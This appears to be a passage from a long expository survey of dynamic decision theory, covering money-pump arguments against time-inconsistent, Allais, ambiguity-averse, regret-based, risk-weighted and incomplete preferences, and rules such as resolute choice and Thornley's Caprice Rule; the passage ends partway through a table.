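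If the weights depend only on the delay, the theorem reproduces Strotz's result that only geometric weights, which shrink by the same factor each day, are consistent. With a factor of 0.9, the agent prefers the 150 on both days, and with 0.6 it prefers the 100 on both. If the weights can depend on the calendar date, other weights can also be consistent, including those with the fixed final date that Everitt and colleagues chose.

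An agent whose horizon moves with it can do much worse than lose 2. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At each step it counts only the rewards of that step and the next, so it always prefers to wait for the slightly larger reward. If it is naive, it waits forever and gets nothing, which is dominated by every plan that collects at some point. A myopic agent would have taken the 1/2. An agent that gives each step's reward a tenth less weight than the previous step's collects 3/4 at the third step and never changes its plan.

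Foresight helps the short-sighted agent here but doesn't determine when it should collect. If it expects to collect at the next step, it waits. If it expects to wait at the next step, it sees no reward from waiting within its horizon, so it collects now. Two sets of predictions would therefore prove correct, one where it collects at any odd step and one where it collects at any even step. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a self-fulfilling plan always exists in their setting, but these plans can differ in value. They take this as another reason to use consistent weights from the start. Small errors in the weights cause little loss. Judged by its first list of weights, an agent loses at most about the sum of the differences between the lists it uses, so rounding errors in geometric weights can't cause the endless waiting.

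### The Allais choices

Agents with constant tastes can also lose for certain because of their attitudes to risk. The economist Maurice Allais proposed two pairs of lotteries, which can be represented by a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Ticket drawn | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1M | $0 | $1M | $0 |
| 2–11 | $1M | $5M | $1M | $5M |
| 12–100 | $1M | $1M | $0 | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because L1 is certain, but prefer L4 to L3, because the chance of winning is small either way and L4 has the larger prize. No assignment of utilities fits both choices. The first requires 0.11 times the utility of $1M to exceed 0.10 times the utility of $5M plus 0.01 times the utility of nothing, and the second requires the opposite. The two pairs differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each pair those tickets pay the same under both lotteries.

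Gustafsson's Constant-Outcomes Money Pump exploits this. His *p* is the chance of drawing one of the first eleven tickets, 0.11. The agent begins with a gamble on a fair coin that gives it L3 on heads and L2 on tails. The exploiter first offers to leave for $1. If the agent refuses, the exploiter makes one more offer between the coin toss and the draw. For $2, he will replace L3 with L4 after heads, or L2 with L1 after tails. Suppose the agent's preferences are strong enough for it to accept either swap.

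| Coin and ticket | Probability | Refuse every offer | Pay $1 at the start | Refuse at first, then pay $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, 1 | 0.005 | $1M | $1M − $1 | −$2 |
| Heads, 2–11 | 0.05 | $1M | $1M − $1 | $5M − $2 |
| Heads, 12–100 | 0.445 | $0 | −$1 | −$2 |
| Tails, 1 | 0.005 | $0 | −$1 | $1M − $2 |
| Tails, 2–11 | 0.05 | $5M | $5M − $1 | $1M − $2 |
| Tails, 12–100 | 0.445 | $1M | $1M − $1 | $1M − $2 |

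Before fees, each of the three plans gives a 5 per cent chance of $5M, a 50 per cent chance of $1M and a 45 per cent chance of nothing. A sophisticated agent knows that if it refuses the first offer, it will pay $2 after the toss. It can therefore pay either $1 now or $2 later for the same chances, so it pays $1. This leaves it $1 worse off in every state than if it had refused every offer.

Myopic and naive agents refuse the first offer, because keeping the gamble for nothing is better than paying $1 for it. They then pay $2 after the toss. Their plan is not dominated in the strict sense, since it does far better than refusing everything if the coin lands heads and the draw is between 2 and 11. But they have paid $2 for chances they already had, which no attitude to risk could make attractive at the start.

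The argument assumes that the agent prefers a smaller fee when the chances are the same, as even a very cautious person would. It also assumes that, after heads, the agent ignores what would have happened after tails, a premise that defenders of resolute choice reject. It doesn't assume that the agent should maximise expected utility.

### Aversion to ambiguity

In Daniel Ellsberg's best-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". As with Allais, the two choices differ only in a payoff that both options share, here the payoff on yellow. Gustafsson uses the same pump against both patterns.

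Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, give a simpler argument that covers many more theories. It uses a fair coin and a second urn, which holds only red and black balls in unknown proportions. An agent that dislikes ambiguity prefers a ticket on heads to one on red, and a ticket on tails to one on black.

Suppose every ticket pays 100 or nothing, and the agent thinks the chance of red is between 0.4 and 0.6. It values a ticket at the lowest expected payoff in that range, so the heads ticket is worth 50 to it and the red ticket 40.

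Now suppose the agent will learn whether the coin and the ball match, where heads matches red and tails matches black. If they match, the coin landed heads exactly when the ball is red, so the chance of heads becomes as uncertain as the chance of red, and the value of the heads ticket falls to 40. If they don't match, the coin landed heads exactly when the ball is black, and the ticket's value again falls to 40. The red ticket is worth 40 in both cases, so the agent knows in advance that either answer will remove its preference for the heads ticket.

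Suppose the agent holds a heads ticket on which it owes 1. An exploiter offers to leave if the agent pays another 1. Otherwise he will tell it whether the coin and the ball match, and then offer to swap its ticket and debt for a red ticket with no debt. After either answer the agent would accept the swap, because it would value the red ticket at 40 and its own ticket, less the debt, at 39. A sophisticated agent foresees this and pays, since paying leaves it with 48, while refusing leads to the red ticket, which it values at 40 today. It ends up 1 worse off in every state than if it had refused both offers.

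A myopic or naive agent would not pay at the start, so Elga and Gustafsson give a different series of exchanges for it. The agent starts with a red ticket and 1 in cash, together worth 41. It exchanges these for a heads ticket with a debt of 1, together worth 49. Once it learns whether the coin and the ball match, it values the heads ticket with the debt at 39 and a red ticket alone at 40, so it exchanges the former for the latter. It then has a red ticket again but not the 1 in cash, a certain loss of 1. A sophisticated agent would have declined the first exchange.

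The general proof doesn't depend on how the agent represents its uncertainty. After a match, the heads and red tickets pay the same, and so do tails and black, so the agent must be indifferent within each pair. After a mismatch, it either still prefers heads to red or it doesn't. If it doesn't, its original preference for heads over red has disappeared after both answers, as in the example. If it does, it must also prefer black to tails, because after a mismatch black pays when heads does and tails pays when red does. Its original preference for tails over black has then disappeared after both answers.

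Elga and Gustafsson set out the stronger assumptions behind earlier results of this kind. Teddy Seidenfeld's 1988 proof used lotteries with externally fixed probabilities and a strong form of backward reasoning. In 1993, Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton assumed most of Savage's axioms, including one that says an agent's choice of which event to bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2009 that naive agents who are averse to ambiguity can choose a dominated plan, but thought that sophisticated choice avoided the problem. Elga and Gustafsson need none of these conditions. They also don't assume the sure-thing principle, because doing so would beg the question against people who share Ellsberg's preferences.

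Elga and Gustafsson still assume that the agent can rank any two options, and that its rankings are transitive, before and after it learns something. Preferences with gaps raise separate problems. They also assume that any preference is strong enough to survive some small fee, which excludes agents for whom ambiguity only breaks ties. The assumption most open to challenge is that, after the news, the agent compares tickets only by what they pay in states that are still possible. Many theories that reject the sure-thing principle accept this assumption, but it fails for an agent that still cares about what it would have received in states now ruled out. Elga and Gustafsson also acknowledge that their conclusion, that sensitivity to ambiguity is irrational, depends on further arguments that link irrationality to exploitation.

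### Rules that minimise regret

Some decision rules use regret instead of a single prior. A plan's regret in a given state is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff any available plan would have given in that state. Minimax regret recommends the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Because regret depends on which plans are available, removing one can change how the others rank.

Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, use this to explain procrastination. A student has an exam in two days and doesn't know whether it will be easy or hard. The following payoffs fit their conditions.

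| Plan | Easy exam | Hard exam | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Play both days | 7 | 2 | 8 |

The student plays on the first day and plans to study on the second. By then, she can no longer study on both days, so the best payoff in a hard exam has dropped from 10 to 4. When she compares only the two remaining options, the largest regret is 3 for studying and 2 for playing, so a naive student plays again. She therefore carries out the plan she originally ranked last, although she has learned nothing and her tastes haven't changed.

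A sophisticated student expects this and rules out playing and then studying. Of the two plans left, studying on both days has the smaller regret, so she starts studying at once. Now suppose a friend offers to lock away her games on the second day for a fee of 0.5. Playing, paying the friend and then studying yields 3.5 in either exam. Its largest regret is 6.5, compared with 7 for studying on both days, so she pays the friend. In both states she gets 0.5 less than if she had played and then studied without the friend's help.

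Halpern and Leung's remedy is to keep counting the options that the student has given up. On the second day, studying would then still have a regret of 6 and playing a regret of 8, so she would study. They prove that an agent that calculates regret this way never reverses its plan as long as it learns nothing along the way. If it does learn something, it can reverse its plan unless its beliefs meet further conditions. Counting lost options also means rejecting the assumption that only what is still possible matters, so the pumps for Allais and Ellsberg preferences don't automatically apply.

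When an agent combines regret with foresight, it is unclear which plans she should measure regret against. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) describes a diner who is allergic to either MSG or basil but doesn't know which. Her best plan is to order plain rice at a Chinese restaurant, which has a maximum regret of 5. Once she is there, the Italian restaurant is no longer an option, and the maximum regret is 3 for rice and 2 for stir-fry, so she orders stir-fry. A diner who foresees this goes to the Italian restaurant instead. She could measure regret against all three plans or only against those she would carry out. Both methods give the same answer here, but they differ in other cases.

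### What foresight can and can't prevent

An agent that foresees its own later choices can avoid some losses by refusing the first step. This works when the first step is worth taking only if the agent later does something that it won't do. The swap on day 0 was attractive only if the agent would then wait until day 11, and the heads ticket was attractive only if the agent would keep it after the news.

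Foresight can't make the later preference agree with the earlier one. If an agent dislikes what it expects to choose later, it will pay for a way to prevent that choice, and an exploiter can sell it one. The size of the disagreement usually limits the price. The agent with the claim to 150 would pay up to 3.41 on day 0, the difference between 12.50 and 9.09, and the agent with the heads ticket would pay up to 9. With circular preferences, there may be no such limit. If adding the same small sum to both sides of a comparison never changes the coffee drinker's preferences, Gustafsson can extend the Upfront Money Pump until the drinker pays over $1,000,000 for the original cup.

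An agent could answer that it will never meet anyone who makes such offers. Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant, because whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on whom it happens to meet, and he doesn't claim that circular preferences do harm in practice. But for an agent that only wants to avoid losses, the likelihood of such offers matters a great deal. Few people will ever be told whether a coin matches a ball from an unknown urn. Changing tastes are a more practical problem, since a bank that sells locked accounts charges its fee without trying to exploit anyone.

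## Binding oneself or keeping to the plan

An agent that expects to undo its own plan can either pay for a device that stops it or keep to the plan. Take the agent that values each payment by dividing it by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On day 0 it turned down a dealer's offer to exchange its 100 on day 10 for 150 on day 11 at a fee of 1, because it knew it would later pay another 1 to swap back. Suppose the dealer now also sells a lock, which is a promise never to swap back, for a further 1 on day 0.

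| Plan | What the agent gets | Value on day 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Swap, then refuse to swap back | 150 on day 11, less 1 | 11.50 |
| Swap and buy the lock | 150 on day 11, less 2 | 10.50 |
| Keep the original claim | 100 on day 10 | 9.09 |
| Swap, then swap back | 99 on day 10, less 1 | 8.00 |

A sophisticated agent buys the lock to avoid a dominated plan, and would pay up to 2.41 for it. The lock works, since the agent gets the 150 it wanted. But buying the lock is also dominated, because the agent ends up 1 worse off than if it had swapped and then turned the dealer away on day 10, whatever weights one puts on the two dates.

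Binding has the advantage of working whatever the agent will want later, but the agent must see the need for it in time. A naive agent wouldn't buy the lock, because it expects to wait for the 150 anyway. A lock can also be too rigid. Suppose the later claim has a one in ten chance of proving worthless, the agent will find out on day 10, and the dealer must swap back if asked. The best plan is to swap back only if the claim proves worthless. This plan is worth 0.9 × 12.50 + 0.1 × 9 − 1 = 11.15. With the lock, the agent gets 0.9 × 12.50 − 2 = 9.25. It loses 1 to the fee and another 0.90 because the lock prevents it from swapping back when it should.

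### Whether the better plan was available

The agent could answer that "swap, then refuse" was never a real option, because it would not have refused. The philosopher Brian Hedden's "time-slice rationality" supports this answer. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) explain in *Winning isn't enough* that, on this view, an agent on day 0 and the same agent on day 10 are two decision-makers, and the earlier one matters to the later one only as part of its circumstances. The agent on day 0 should bind the agent on day 10 if it can, but the agent on day 10 has no duty to avoid a loss that appears only when both choices are added up.

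This is good advice for day 0. If an agent knows it will swap back, planning not to would gain it nothing and leave it with the plan worth 8. But it is too lenient a test of whether a way of choosing is any good, because the coffee drinker with circular preferences could use the same defence, as could anyone whose fault is sure to last.

An agent may depart from a plan because it can't keep to it, or only because it now prefers something else. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, retells Peter Hammond's example of a person deciding whether to try an addictive drug. His first choice is to take it while it is harmless and then stop, his second is to leave it alone, and his last is to become an addict. Once he has started, he will prefer to continue. If addiction makes him unable to stop, his first choice isn't available and he should leave the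 drug alone. The discounting agent, however, can keep to its plan by refusing a dealer's offer. The only obstacle is that on day 10 it prefers 99 immediately to 150 a day later. Critics of resolute choice think this preference settles what the agent should do on day 10, while defenders of resolute choice disagree.

### Willpower or a different preference

Edward McClennen and Mark Machina both argued that an agent can carry out its original plan without binding itself, but they explained this differently. An example from Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, shows the difference. An agent knows nothing about how likely events are, so it ranks each option by the sum of its highest and lowest possible payoffs. It can decline a venture or enter it. If it enters and an event *E* occurs, it must either play safe or gamble on another event, *F*. The following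 payoffs fit Jaffray's conditions.

| Plan | No *E* | *E* and *F* | *E* but not *F* | Highest plus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter, then play safe | 8 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Decline | 7 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Enter, then gamble | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

If the agent has entered and *E* occurs, it prefers to gamble, because gambling scores 8 + 0 = 8 and playing safe scores 3 + 3 = 6. A sophisticated agent foresees this and declines to enter, so it gets 1 less in every state than if it had entered and played safe.

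McClennen's resolute agent enters and plays safe. It would gamble if it faced the choice without an earlier plan, but it treats its first evaluation as "dispositive of evaluation in the future", a phrase Lotito quotes. It needs something like willpower, because its plan can require an option the agent would otherwise rank lower.

Machina's agent also plays safe, but it needs no willpower because it prefers to. After *E* it still counts the 8 that it would have received without *E*, since it ran that risk when it entered. Playing safe therefore still scores 11 and gambling 8. The drawback is that the agent's choice now depends on a payoff it can no longer get. If entering had paid 3 instead of 8 without *E*, playing safe would score 6 and gambling 8, so the agent would gamble, even though the outcomes still open to it would be the same.

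Jaffray looks for a compromise in which the agent's preferences depend only on what can still happen, but it accepts a limited loss at each point to reach an undominated plan. The agent first discards dominated plans. Then, working backwards, it vetoes any plan that would require a loss above its limit at some later choice. Here, playing safe after *E* means a loss of 2, so with a limit of 2 the agent enters and plays safe. With a limit of 1 it vetoes that plan, and since it has already discarded declining, it enters and gambles. That plan is undominated, but the agent originally ranked it below declining. In other trees the vetoes may leave no plan at all.

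An agent's earlier and later selves may not be able to cooperate like this. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra treat them as players in a game, each looking after its own interests, which leads to sophisticated choice. Jaffray replies that parts of one mind can't bluff or betray each other, because they can't hide their intentions. But he admits that a self that exists only after *E* may not care what would have happened if *E* had not occurred.

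### Choices the agent never got to make

If outcomes that could have happened but didn't still matter to a choice, the agent needs to know what it would have done in the branches it didn't reach. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, compares two ways of settling this. In his example, a fair coin toss determines which of two choices the agent faces. After heads, it chooses between X (an even chance of $112 or nothing), Y (an even chance of $100 or nothing) and Z ($40 for certain). After tails, it chooses between A (an even chance of $100 or nothing) and B ($40 for certain). The agent gives extra weight to certainty rather than maximising expected utility. Wakker uses a standard formula to work out how it values each whole plan.

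| | A after tails | B after tails |
|---|---|---|
| X after heads | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| Y after heads | 24.2 | 23.9 |
| Z after heads | 23.9 | 25.7 |

The best plan is X with A. Suppose the coin lands heads. Under committed updating, which Wakker says was the usual method, the agent keeps A, the best plan's choice for tails, fixed. It reads down the column for A and ranks X first, then Y, then Z. Under strategic updating, the agent gives each option the value of the best plan that includes it. X still gets 26.0, but Z now gets 25.7 and Y gets 24.2, so Z ranks above Y.

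Both methods choose X, so their choices differ only if X isn't available. The best plan is then Z with B, because it guarantees $40, and a resolute agent chooses Z after heads. Committed updating ranked Y above Z, but only because X was available and went best with A. If X had gone best with B, the same method would have ranked Z above Y. Wakker objects that the value of Z shouldn't depend on which other options are available. He proves that strategic updating agrees with resolute choice whatever the options are.

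Resolute choice looks difficult because the agent has to consider what it might have chosen in situations that never arose. Wakker calls resolute choice intractable for this reason, and says that a reader who finds strategic updating unattractive should take his result as a criticism of resolute choice. Machina suggests that an agent can ignore events from long ago once they have little bearing on its future.

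### Should only the remaining options count?

Both versions reject Decision-Tree Separability, which Gustafsson describes as the principle that whether an option is rational at some point doesn't depend on parts of the tree the agent can't reach from there. The money pumps for Allais and Ellsberg preferences rely on this principle, as does a 1988 result of Hammond's. Wakker summarises that result as showing that solving a tree backwards in the usual way, while also matching the agent's prior plans, essentially requires expected utility. An agent with other attitudes to risk must therefore give something up. Karni and Safra gave up the agreement between earlier and later preferences, while Machina and McClennen gave up separability.

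Machina's best-known argument for keeping to the plan concerns a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. The coin favours Abigail. Benjamin points out that his mother preferred a toss to simply giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses, and seems right to, although her options are the same as before the toss. Gustafsson answers that they aren't the same, because Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her, and the mother cares which it is. Once the outcomes include fairness, she needs to consider only what lies ahead.

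Gustafsson doesn't think sticking to a plan is a difference worth caring about in this way. He distinguishes six accounts of what happens when an agent adopts a plan, and rejects all of them as answers to money-pump arguments.

| Approach | After adopting a plan, the agent | Gustafsson's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | follows it even if it prefers not to | It is irrational to choose against one's overall preference |
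| Revision | changes its preferences to suit the plan | If the agent needs new preferences, something was wrong with the old ones |
| Constraint | becomes unable to depart from it | People can still depart from plans they have adopted |
| Second-order | keeps its preferences but also wants to be steadfast, and acts on that | This want already belongs among its overall preferences |
| Fine-grained | cares whether an outcome came from sticking to the plan | Having once decided on something is not in itself a reason to do it |
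| Conservative | follows it unless it prefers not to | If it doesn't prefer the plan either, departing from it seems harmless |

He has another argument against the revision and constraint approaches. If adopting a plan changes what the agent wants or can do later, then adopting it is an option that the original tree didn't contain. If we add that option with a high enough cost, the agent will turn it down and face the original money pump. On this view, willpower is another lock, and the discounting agent should use it only if the effort costs less than 2.41.

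This counts against the claim that willpower makes every set of preferences safe, because Gustafsson needs only one possible decision tree in which willpower takes too much effort. It is less relevant to someone deciding what to do. An agent that can effortlessly resolve to refuse the dealer does better than one that buys a lock, and it needn't worry that willpower might have taken more effort.

The objection that the agent chooses against its own preference is more serious. The philosopher David Gauthier defended planning with a different test, under which an agent should carry out a plan if doing so is better than what it would have had without the plan. In the venture, an agent that plays safe after *E* gets 3. Without the plan it would have declined and now have 2, so it should play safe. The discounting agent's plan fails this test if no lock is for sale, because on day 10 the agent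 values waiting at 75 and without the plan would have had 100 in hand. If a lock is for sale, the agent would otherwise have swapped and paid for the lock, so keeping to the swap saves it 1.

Gustafsson considers an argument of this kind and replies that the comparison was a good reason to adopt the plan but no longer applies after *E*. The alternative to 3 is then a gamble on 8 or nothing, rather than 2. The agent prefers that gamble and can have it without giving back anything it gained by entering. This reply is convincing if the agent's preferences concern only what can still happen. Machina's agent can answer that its preferences always concerned the whole venture, including the branch without *E*, so it isn't choosing against them.

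That reply isn't equally good for every agent. The discounting agent has two conflicting views about 100 on day 10 and 150 on day 11, and nothing about the first makes it more authoritative than the second. An agent with an unusual attitude to risk may not have changed its mind. It cares about how the possible results of the whole plan are spread out, which it can't see by looking at one branch.

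### Caution about risk

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends such an agent. Her theory replaces expected utility with risk-weighted expected utility. To value a gamble, one starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that improvement. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this gives expected utility. Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* discusses an agent called Rhoda, for whom *r*(*p*) = *p*². An even chance of 100 or nothing is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25 to Rhoda and 50 to an expected-utility maximiser.

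Suppose a fair coin is about to be tossed twice, with all payoffs in utility. If the first toss lands heads, Rhoda gets 100. If it lands tails, she can either take 36 or bet on the second toss, getting 100 for heads and nothing for tails.

Before the first toss, the plan to bet gives her a 3/4 chance of 100, which is worth (3/4)² × 100 = 56.25 to her. The plan to take 36 guarantees her 36 and gives her a 1/2 chance of 64 more, which is worth 36 + 0.25 × 64 = 52. So she prefers the plan to bet. But if the first toss lands tails and she considers only what is left, the bet is worth 25 to her, so she takes the 36.

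If somebody offers to bind a sophisticated Rhoda to the bet for a fee of 2, she accepts, because 54.25 is more than 52. She then has 2 less in every state than if she had made the bet without being bound. Briggs (2020) criticizes the theory for this kind of result in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*. Preferences that violate the sure-thing principle can lead an agent to a dominated plan.

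Buchak claimed that both sophisticated and resolute choice could show Rhoda to be rational over time. Briggs disputes the claim about sophisticated choice, and Buchak maintains it. Their disagreement again depends on which plans count as available. If Rhoda would not make the bet without binding herself, then she chose the best of the plans she would carry out, but she wasted 2 if everything she could do counts as available. A resolute Rhoda avoids the issue, because after tails she bets to complete the 3/4 chance of 100 that she wanted.

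Briggs's other criticism also applies to a resolute Rhoda. An expected-utility maximiser can simplify a tree by replacing a later gamble with its value. If Rhoda does this, replacing the bet with 25, the plan to bet looks like an even chance of 100 or 25, worth 25 + 0.25 × 75 = 43.75. The plan is actually worth 56.25 to her, and the error is large enough to make her choose the wrong plan. Parts of a plan have no stable value for her, so she has to compare whole plans. Buchak replies that Rhoda can still simplify her decisions in natural ways, and points out that Briggs's objection concerns a practical disadvantage and doesn't in itself show that only expected-utility maximisers are rational.

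### When there is only one choice to make

An updateless agent compares whole plans, chooses one by its prior, and then carries it out. This removes much of the usual case for expected utility. A money pump for Allais preferences relies on a conflict between what an agent chooses at one point and what it chooses at another, which can't arise if the agent chooses only once. The agent will avoid dominated plans as long as it can rank all the plans without cycles and always ranks a plan above any plan it dominates.

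Many rankings other than expected utility meet that condition. Rhoda's does, and if she chooses once, she bets without paying for the lock. The rule that adds the highest payoff to the lowest also meets it, because a plan that does better in every state has both a higher maximum and a higher minimum. An agent with that rule enters the venture and plays safe.

An agent who keeps to a plan may act in ways that no single set of preferences seems to explain when each action is considered separately. Rhoda, for example, turns down 36 for a bet that she would refuse on any other day. A critic could say that an agent's actions should make sense together without reference to a plan, and that this is part of what makes them the actions of one agent. That demand is reasonable, but it goes beyond avoiding dominated plans.

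One theorem seems to bring expected utility back. Suppose there are finitely many states and plans, payoffs are measured in utility, and the agent may choose between plans at random. Then, if no plan or mixture of plans has a higher expected payoff than a given plan in every state, that plan has the highest expected utility under some prior. Such results are called complete class theorems. Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, regards them as a more purely consequentialist foundation for decision theory than the better-known arguments.

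The proof is geometrical. Treat each plan as a point, with one coordinate for its payoff in each state. Mixing plans fills in the space between the points, producing a shape without dents or holes. If nothing in this shape beats a certain plan in every state, then a flat surface can pass through that plan with the whole shape on one side and every point that would beat the plan on the other. The slope of the surface gives a weight for each state. None of the weights can be negative, because the points that would beat the plan extend without limit toward higher payoffs in each state. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are a prior, and no plan has a higher expected utility under that prior than the original plan.

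Game theory has a closely related theorem, with the other player's moves in place of states. A strategy is rationalisable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the other player will do, given that the other player chooses in the same way. *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* (2024) credits David Pearce and Douglas Bernheim with proving independently, in 1984, that the rationalisable strategies in a finite two-player game are exactly those left after repeatedly removing the strictly dominated ones.

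Conversely, a plan that is best by a prior with no zero probabilities can't be dominated. Jaffray points out that this makes undominated plans easy to find, but that the method misses some of them. The earlier choice between (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1) is an example, even if the third plan's payoffs rise slightly to (1.1, 1.1). Neither of the other plans dominates the third, but a coin toss between them has a higher expected payoff in both states, so no prior makes the third plan best.

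If the two states are equally likely, Rhoda would still choose (1.1, 1.1). To her, (4, 0) and (0, 4) are worth 0.25 × 4 = 1 each, and so is the mixture, which gives her an even chance of 4. The theorem counts against her only if she should value the mixture at its expected payoff, which she denies. The theorem therefore can't persuade someone who rejects expected utility for gambles with known chances. It shows how an agent that already accepts expected utility for a coin toss must treat its other uncertainties. Dutch book arguments don't give a reason to accept expected utility for the coin toss either, because, as *There are no coherence theorems* points out, they constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences.

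Clifton and DiGiovanni make a different objection, which applies even if one accepts all the theorem's conditions. They say such results show only that an agent must behave as if it had some prior and utility function. The agent needn't write down probabilities or calculate with them, and the prior that fits its behaviour may have nothing to do with what it believes.

Suppose Rhoda can take either 45 for certain or a bet that pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads. She takes the 45, because the bet is worth 25 to her. Her choice is the best one under any prior that gives heads a probability of 0.45 or less, but she thinks heads and tails are equally likely and is being cautious.

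A plan that covers more choices leaves less room for this. Suppose Rhoda also gets a second offer on the same toss, of 45 for certain or a bet that pays 100 if the coin lands tails. If she considered each offer by itself, she would take 45 twice and get 90. That plan is dominated, because betting both times would give her 100 however the coin landed. When she compares whole plans, she sees this and bets twice. Betting twice is best by any prior that gives heads a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, a range that includes what she actually believes.

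In the discussion under *Winning isn't enough*, a defender of the post says that the prior is only a mathematical device for describing how the agent behaves, so it need not be among the beliefs the agent finds reasonable. A commenter replies that there is always some chance that someone will ask the agent to bet on any question, so an undominated plan must settle in advance what odds the agent would accept on every question. The commenter adds that an agent should bet only at odds it finds reasonable. Asked why those odds must match the prior, the commenter says that an agent betting at other odds would not be maximising expected value by that prior, so the prior would not describe its behaviour.

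The theorem places no condition on how the agent arrives at its plan. An agent could hold a range of probabilities, rule out the plans that do badly under all of them, and choose among the rest on moral grounds or out of caution. Clifton and DiGiovanni describe such a rule and say that it avoids sure losses. The drawback, as the commenter points out, is that the more bets the plan covers, the more completely the agent has to act on one set of odds, even if it has no more confidence in those odds than in many others.

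## Agents whose preferences have gaps

An agent has a gap in its preferences when it neither prefers one of two options to the other nor counts them as equally good. An agent that rules out only the plans that do badly by every standard it accepts may be left with several plans it can't rank. Its preferences are then incomplete, so the proof that working out the plan again is safe doesn't cover it.

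*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) gives the example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a poet. Law pays better, poetry is more fulfilling, and the person choosing has no exact rate for trading pay against fulfillment. Suppose a graduate scores her options like this.

| Option | Pay | Fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| A: a job in law | 5 | 2 |
| A+: the same job with a raise | 6 | 2 |
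| B: a life as a poet | 1 | 9 |

She prefers one option to another if it scores at least as high on both scales and higher on at least one. She therefore prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them.

She isn't indifferent between A and B, because then even a small raise would make her prefer law. Her preferences also can't be represented on a single utility scale where a lack of preference means a tie. B would then be worth the same as both A and A+, so A and A+ would be worth the same, even though she prefers A+. Offering a small improvement is a common test for a gap, but it requires other assumptions. Somebody who is indifferent between any two options that are close enough might also answer that A+ beats A and that B ties with both. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact rationality conditions under which such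 tests reveal incompleteness.

### Two series of swaps

Suppose the graduate has an offer of A+. She can swap it for B, and if she does, she can then swap B for A. She doesn't prefer A+ to B or B to A, so neither swap goes against her preferences. But if she makes both, she ends up in the same law job without the raise. Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump.

An agent with gaps in her preferences can't always protect herself by swapping only for something she strictly prefers. In the single-sweetening money pump, she starts with A, can swap it for B, and can then swap B for A+, which is A with a raise. If she refuses the first swap because she doesn't prefer B to A, she never gets the raise.

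| Plan | Souring: starts with A+ | Sweetening: starts with A |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the first swap | A+ | A |
| Make only the first swap | B | B |
| Make both swaps | A | A+ |

In each column, the plan that ends with A+ dominates the plan that ends with A. But unlike the coffee drinker with circular preferences, she can always choose an undominated plan without acting against a preference, so she only needs a rule that picks one.

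### Thornley's rule

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option that it strictly disprefers to something it has already turned down. In the souring tree, the graduate has turned nothing down at the start, so she may keep A+ or swap it for B. If she swaps, she has turned down A+, which she strictly prefers to A, so she must refuse the later offer of A and keep B.

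For the sweetening tree, Thornley adds a forward-looking rule that an agent shouldn't settle on an option if it will be able to settle on one it strictly prefers. The graduate sees that swapping twice would get her A+, so she doesn't settle for A. She makes the first swap and can then either keep B or take A+. Both rules follow from what Thornley calls the Caprice Rule. Under this rule, an agent discards any series of swaps if another available series is at least as good on all of the agent's scales and better on at least one. It then chooses freely among those that remain.

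Thornley argues that looking back in this way never makes an agent act against a strict preference. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what offers are coming, and that it can predict its later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. It would have turned down X only if at least one of Y and Z was not worse than X. Now suppose the rule excludes Y because X is better, even though the agent prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, X is also better than Z. Both options are then worse than X, so the agent would not have turned X down.

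### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this idea into a formal rule and proves when it works. The rule builds on Strong Maximality, which Bradley (2015) names in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Under Strong Maximality, an agent first removes every option that is worse, by its own preferences, than another option. It then removes any option it considers exactly as good as one it has removed. For example, suppose it prefers W to X and is indifferent between X and Y, but can't compare W with Y. It removes X because W is better, and then removes Y because Y is exactly as good as X. Bradley doesn't require transitive preferences, only that the agent never has a circle of options, each at least as good as the next, that contains a strict preference.

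Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this to plans and adds a tie-breaker. Among the currently acceptable plans, the agent may pick any that wasn't strictly worse than another plan at an earlier point. In the souring tree, the graduate starts with three plans and discards the one with both swaps, because it leads to A when she could have A+. If she swaps A+ for B, A+ is no longer available, so both B and A pass Strong Maximality, but the tie-breaker excludes A. In the sweetening tree, she first rules out keeping A, then swaps it for B, and may then keep B or take A+.

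Petersen proves different results for different ways of choosing.

| Way of choosing | Rule | What the agent avoids | Where this holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Strong Maximality | Losses that its preferences force on it | Trees without chance events |
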